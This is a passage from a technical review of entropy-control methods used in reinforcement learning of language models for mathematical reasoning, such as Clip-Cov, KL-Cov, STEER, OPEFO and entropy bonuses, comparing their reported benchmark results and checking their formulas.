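PPO's clipping and its replacements depend on how far a token's probability has moved since sampling. Other methods weight each token in the update according to its probability, advantage or predicted effect on entropy. A few add a term to the objective that rewards entropy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Entropy falls when likely tokens also have high advantages. Cui and colleagues therefore weaken the updates of the few tokens that contribute most to this covariance. They give each token in the batch a score,

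$$\text{Cov}(y_t) = \big(\log\pi(y_t) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_t - \bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov then takes two steps:

1. It finds the tokens whose scores lie between a lower and an upper bound.
2. It picks some of them at random, up to a fixed fraction of the batch, and removes their gradients.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses Clip-Cov as a baseline and gives its original settings as bounds of 1 and 5 and a fraction of 0.0002. At that fraction, Clip-Cov would drop 200 tokens from a batch of a million.

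KL-Cov ranks the tokens by score and keeps all their gradients, but subtracts a penalty from the objective for the highest-ranked ones. The penalty is the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one, multiplied by a coefficient. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists the settings as the top 0.02% of tokens and a coefficient of 1. The two policies are identical at the first step on a batch, so the penalty has no gradient at that step. KL-Cov therefore takes effect only from the second step, as ratio clipping does, while Clip-Cov takes effect from the first.

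Clip-Cov's default bounds mostly select unlikely tokens in incorrect responses, although likely tokens in correct responses are the obvious targets. A token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by no more than the size of that average, which is roughly the entropy. At an entropy of 0.25 nats, a near-certain token would need an advantage of 4 to reach the minimum score of 1, but the largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. A token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 scores 2.5. At this entropy, Clip-Cov therefore removes only penalties on rare tokens. PPO's lower clip also removes such penalties, which raises entropy. At 0.73 nats, an advantage of 1.4 is enough for a near-certain token, so likely tokens in correct responses can qualify too.

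verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library that Cui and colleagues used, gives their results on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B, reported average (%) | 7B, plain mean (%) | 32B, reported average (%) | 32B, plain mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
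| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, and Clip-Cov has a higher plain mean than KL-Cov at 7B. At 32B, KL-Cov's largest gains over GRPO are on AIME 2024 and 2025, at about 15 points each, or four to five problems out of 30. Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on the AMC contest at both model sizes, contrary to verl's claim of improvements on every benchmark.

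### What other teams found

Three teams reran these methods as baselines for their own. The table shows each method's average accuracy on mathematics. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Team | Model | GRPO (%) | Clip-Cov (%) | KL-Cov (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | 41.2 | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
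| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.8 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.4 | 27.8 | 23.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 |

(For Qwen3-4B-Base, the Clip-Cov and KL-Cov figures are means of the benchmark scores. The averages printed in the paper, 48.9% and 49.2%, don't match those scores.)

Clip-Cov beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 1.5 points in one study and 5.2 in another, although both studies used the same 17,000 training problems. When Xu and colleagues took one gradient step per batch instead of eight, GRPO reached 50.1% on both of the models they trained, almost matching Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. This change therefore produced most of the benefit they measured, without any entropy method.

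Clip-Cov can also fail. In the 7B run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. GRPO gets almost no training signal once almost every response is wrong. The score in the table comes from a checkpoint before the failure. Each of these runs used a single seed.

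Verma's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports better results with Clip-Cov. In an agent-training run, the original settings kept entropy in a band that drifted slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on the simpler questions improved.

### Damping rare tokens

Yang and colleagues want to protect common tokens from the large gradients of rare ones. Their first method, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by

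$$\alpha\,\pi(y_t) + (1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a near-certain token keeps its full advantage and a very unlikely one keeps 70%. The second method, Lopti, splits each batch's tokens at a probability of 0.5 and updates the model on the less likely tokens first, then on the more likely ones. If the first update lowers the probability of a rewarded token in the high-probability group, that token's gradient is larger in the second update, which can correct the error. Reversing the order made performance worse than ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data.

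On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, the two methods improved the score of a GRPO-trained 3B model by a relative 36% and 38% separately, and by 46% together. The gains were largest on puzzles with many characters. Advantage Reweighting needs tuning because values of $\alpha$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO on the puzzles, while 0.1 worked best on mathematics.

The gains on mathematics are much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's average score improved by 0.6 to 1.3 points across two training sets, and combining the methods added nothing. The average mixes accuracy with pass@16 on AIME 2024. Without pass@16, the gain on the smaller training set disappears (41.0% for GRPO, 40.9% with reweighting and 41.1% with Lopti). On the larger set, reweighting still gains 1.3 points and Lopti 0.6.

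### Weights based on predicted entropy change

Hao and colleagues use their estimate of each token's effect on entropy, $\Omega$, to set its weight. Their method, STEER, multiplies the token's gradient by

$$\exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right),$$

where the maximum is over the batch. They choose $\alpha$ so that the lowest weight is 0.7. A token with a tenth of the largest predicted change keeps 96% of its gradient, and most weights stayed close to 1 in the first ten steps. STEER weakens large rises in entropy as well as large falls, because too much entropy can also harm training.

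Over two runs, STEER averaged 48.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.4 points above GRPO and 2.9 above Clip-Cov. On Qwen2.5-14B it beat GRPO by 2.3 points. In a harder test, the researchers loosened PPO's clipping limits so much that they almost never applied. GRPO's entropy collapsed, an entropy bonus drove entropy up rapidly, and STEER's entropy fell at first and then held steady. In that setting, STEER scored 48.5% and GRPO scored 44.9%.

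STEER's tests are broader than most. It also beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points on code generation and code editing with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers report gains on a Llama and a Mistral model. It is less clear why such mild weights work so well. The estimate used to set the weights explained less than a fifth of the variance in measured entropy changes. A GRPO run with a matched lower learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from smaller updates.

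On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), by Xu and colleagues, uses the direction of the predicted change as well. It takes one gradient step per batch and adds up the predicted entropy decreases, $D$, and increases, $I$. It then multiplies the gradients of entropy-raising tokens by $1+\lambda$ and those of entropy-lowering tokens by $1-\lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{D-I}{D+I}.$$

This makes the two predicted totals equal. In the example with answers X, Y and W, the average decreases total 0.064 nats and the average increases total 0.007, so $\lambda$ is 0.80. Y's updates would then count 1.8 times as much as before, and those of X and W a fifth as much. Holding entropy steady can therefore remove most of the learning from common correct answers and from mistakes.

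The formula printed for OPEFO underestimates the correction needed. Drawing a token with probability $p$ changes its own logit in proportion to $1-p$, and entropy changes with that logit in proportion to $p$, so the estimate should contain $p(1-p)$. Xu and colleagues use $(1-p)^2$ instead, which exaggerates the effect of rare tokens. In the example, their formula makes the two totals look almost balanced and gives a $\lambda$ of only 0.11.

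OPEFO averaged 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with one step per batch, and its entropy stayed steady. The lead on Qwen3-4B-Base was 1.8 points. However, the researchers report an average $\lambda$ of 0.001, which would change most gradients by about a tenth of a percent. It is hard to see how so small a change could prevent entropy collapse and add two points of accuracy. A run with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.001 scored 49.8%, about the same as GRPO with one step. (The ablation table makes this look like a gain of 4.3 points, because its baseline row repeats the scores of GRPO with eight steps.)

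### Should rare tokens count for less or for more?

Yang and colleagues' Advantage Reweighting reduces the influence of rare tokens, while clip-higher is meant to let their probabilities grow. The two methods conflict only partly, because clip-higher affects only rewarded tokens (those with positive advantage), whereas Advantage Reweighting weakens both rewards and penalties. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy and penalising one lowers it, so weakening both can leave the balance between these effects almost unchanged.

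With $\alpha = 0.3$, the weights for X, Y and W are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.79. The average weight is 0.84, and the expected fall in entropy also shrinks to 84%, from 0.057 nats to 0.048. In this example, Advantage Reweighting affects entropy as a slightly lower learning rate would.

Advantage Reweighting and clip-higher also address different problems. Yang and colleagues measured whether updates move rewarded common tokens in the right direction and whether accuracy improves. DAPO introduced clip-higher to stop entropy from collapsing and responses from becoming identical. Advantage Reweighting reduces a rare token's gradient by at most 10% to 30%, whereas clipping removes all of it, so a developer could combine clip-higher with mild reweighting.

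Protecting common tokens and preserving variety still conflict on rewarded rare tokens, because the first requires smaller updates on these tokens and the second requires larger ones. Weakening only the penalties on rare tokens would serve both aims, and Clip-Cov does roughly this at low entropy. But Qi and colleagues found that letting more of these penalties through made early learning much faster, so removing them may slow it. Applying Advantage Reweighting separately to rewarded and penalised tokens would show which part of the method helps.

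### Learning mostly from wrong answers

Other methods change the relative weight of correct and incorrect responses. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B either with a reward of +1 on correct responses only or with a reward of −1 on incorrect responses only. They also tested Weighted-REINFORCE, which uses both rewards but multiplies the one for correct responses by 0.1.

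| Training | MATH pass@1 (%) | MATH pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025 pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong responses alone raised pass@1 on MATH almost as much as GRPO did and left pass@256 where it started. It also kept entropy near its original level, while training on correct responses alone made entropy fall quickly. The AIME differences at pass@256 are less certain, since 6.7 points is two problems out of 30.

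A penalty on a wrong token passes its probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are, as Zhu and colleagues explain. They say this preserves diversity, but it favours common answers over rare ones. For example, penalising one draw of a wrong token W by 1 raises the logit of a common alternative X by 0.6 and that of a rare alternative Y by 0.1, which increases the ratio of X's probability to Y's from 6 to almost 10.

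The average update does not explain the contrast either. If the logits are free parameters and the samples come from the current policy, choosing whether to train on correct or wrong responses only changes the baseline, and Weighted-REINFORCE differs from ordinary REINFORCE only in its step size.

Clipping is a more likely cause, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it does not qualitatively change their analysis. They took at least four gradient steps per batch, so the upper clip could have lowered entropy in the run trained on correct responses, and the lower clip could have raised it in the run trained on wrong ones.

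Training on wrong responses alone noticeably reduced performance after several hundred gradient steps, which did not happen with Weighted-REINFORCE. When Hao and colleagues reran Weighted-REINFORCE, they found no gain in average accuracy over GRPO (44.0% versus 44.2%). This doesn't contradict the original result, in which the benefit was mainly at large $k$.

A fixed weight of 0.1 may suit one stage of training and not another. Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which adjusts the weight on rewarded tokens during training to regulate entropy, and report competitive performance. EntroPIC (2025) adjusts the weights of positive and negative samples with a proportional–integral controller. The proportional part responds to the current gap between entropy and its target, and the integral part responds to the accumulated gap, which corrects persistent drift.

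### Entropy bonuses and controllers

The oldest remedy adds the entropy, times a coefficient $\tau$, to the training objective. This changes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to $-\tau\,\pi(v)(\log\pi(v)+H)$, which lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bonus therefore penalises correct tokens for having high probability and promotes implausible tokens merely because they are unlikely.

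With a large vocabulary, the entropy bonus can be negligible at first and strong later. Suppose one token has probability 0.999 and 100,000 others share the rest equally. The bonus lowers the leading token's logit by $0.018\tau$ per unit step. If the others' total share grows from 0.1% to 10%, the decrease becomes $1.23\tau$, about 67 times as large.

The reward counteracts the entropy bonus as long as useless tokens cause some responses to fail while others in the same group succeed. In GRPO, when a group is all correct or all wrong, the reward gives no gradient but the bonus still does. This may explain why entropy often explodes late in training, when the model already solves many problems, and why the model then fails to recover.

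An adaptive coefficient solves part of the problem. Jin and colleagues raised the coefficient by a fixed amount after each step with entropy below the target and lowered it by the same amount otherwise. They applied the bonus only while entropy was below the target, so it stopped once entropy had recovered. Because the adjustment is the same size however large the gap is, the coefficient can be slow to respond to a sudden fall in entropy, which may explain the sharp early drop in their run.

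Moving the entropy term into the advantage doesn't necessarily change its effect. If $\tau\log\pi(y_t)$ is subtracted from each sampled token's advantage, the average extra change in a logit equals the gradient of the bonus given above. The sampled version is noisier, but it also tends to favour implausible tokens unless something limits it.

Some methods, including the one in *Reasoning with Exploration*, instead give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy began to fall, it fell faster under this method and a similar one, GTPO, than under GRPO. Updates at uncertain positions change entropy more in either direction, so enlarging them speeds up a rise or fall that has already begun. On Qwen2.5-14B, the method from *Reasoning with Exploration* averaged 41.0%, compared with 42.9% for GRPO.

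Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that control entropy explicitly. REPO modifies the advantages, and ADAPO adapts DAPO's unequal clipping limits during training. The best argument for this approach is their finding that models that had kept their entropy learned a second task better.

### Gains at large $k$

Higher entropy did not reliably improve pass@k. In the AIME 2024 tests by Xu and colleagues, none of Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and the fixed entropy bonus improved on GRPO's pass@64. OPEFO reached 68.4%, 1.9 points above GRPO with one step per batch, but that gap is little more than half a problem.

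KL-Cov's results on MATH-500 are slightly better. Yu and colleagues measured a pass@64 of 93.6% at 3B and 94.0% at 7B, compared with 93.0% for GRPO at both sizes. The untrained 7B model scored 94.8%, so KL-Cov recovered about half of what GRPO had lost at that size. Hao and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, STEER had the best pass@256, pass@512 and pass@1024 on the AIME contests. Advantage Reweighting raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 35.6% with one training set but only from 32.2% to 33.3% with the other.

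The evidence that training on wrong answers helps at large $k$ is stronger, because it includes the MATH benchmark as well as small contests. On MATH, though, this training only preserved the original model's pass@256 without raising it. All these comparisons used Qwen models, mostly with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and in each case the team proposing a method ran the rival methods itself.

To find out what kind of variety helps, Yu and colleagues used a language model to sort correct solutions by strategy and checked the sorting against human judgments. They calculated the effective number of strategies, which is $e$ raised to the entropy over strategies. Every trained model had a lower effective number than the original, retaining between 83.7% and 99.9% of it. Methods that retained more tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six methods at 3B and 1.00 across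 five at 7B. A different method also called GTPO retained the least at both sizes, and its token entropy fell close to zero early in training. It also had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes, 85.6% at 3B and 89.6% at 7B. EP-GRPO, which Yu and colleagues developed, retained the most. It matched the untrained model's pass@64 of 94.8% at 7B, but its average accuracy was below GRPO's at both sizes.
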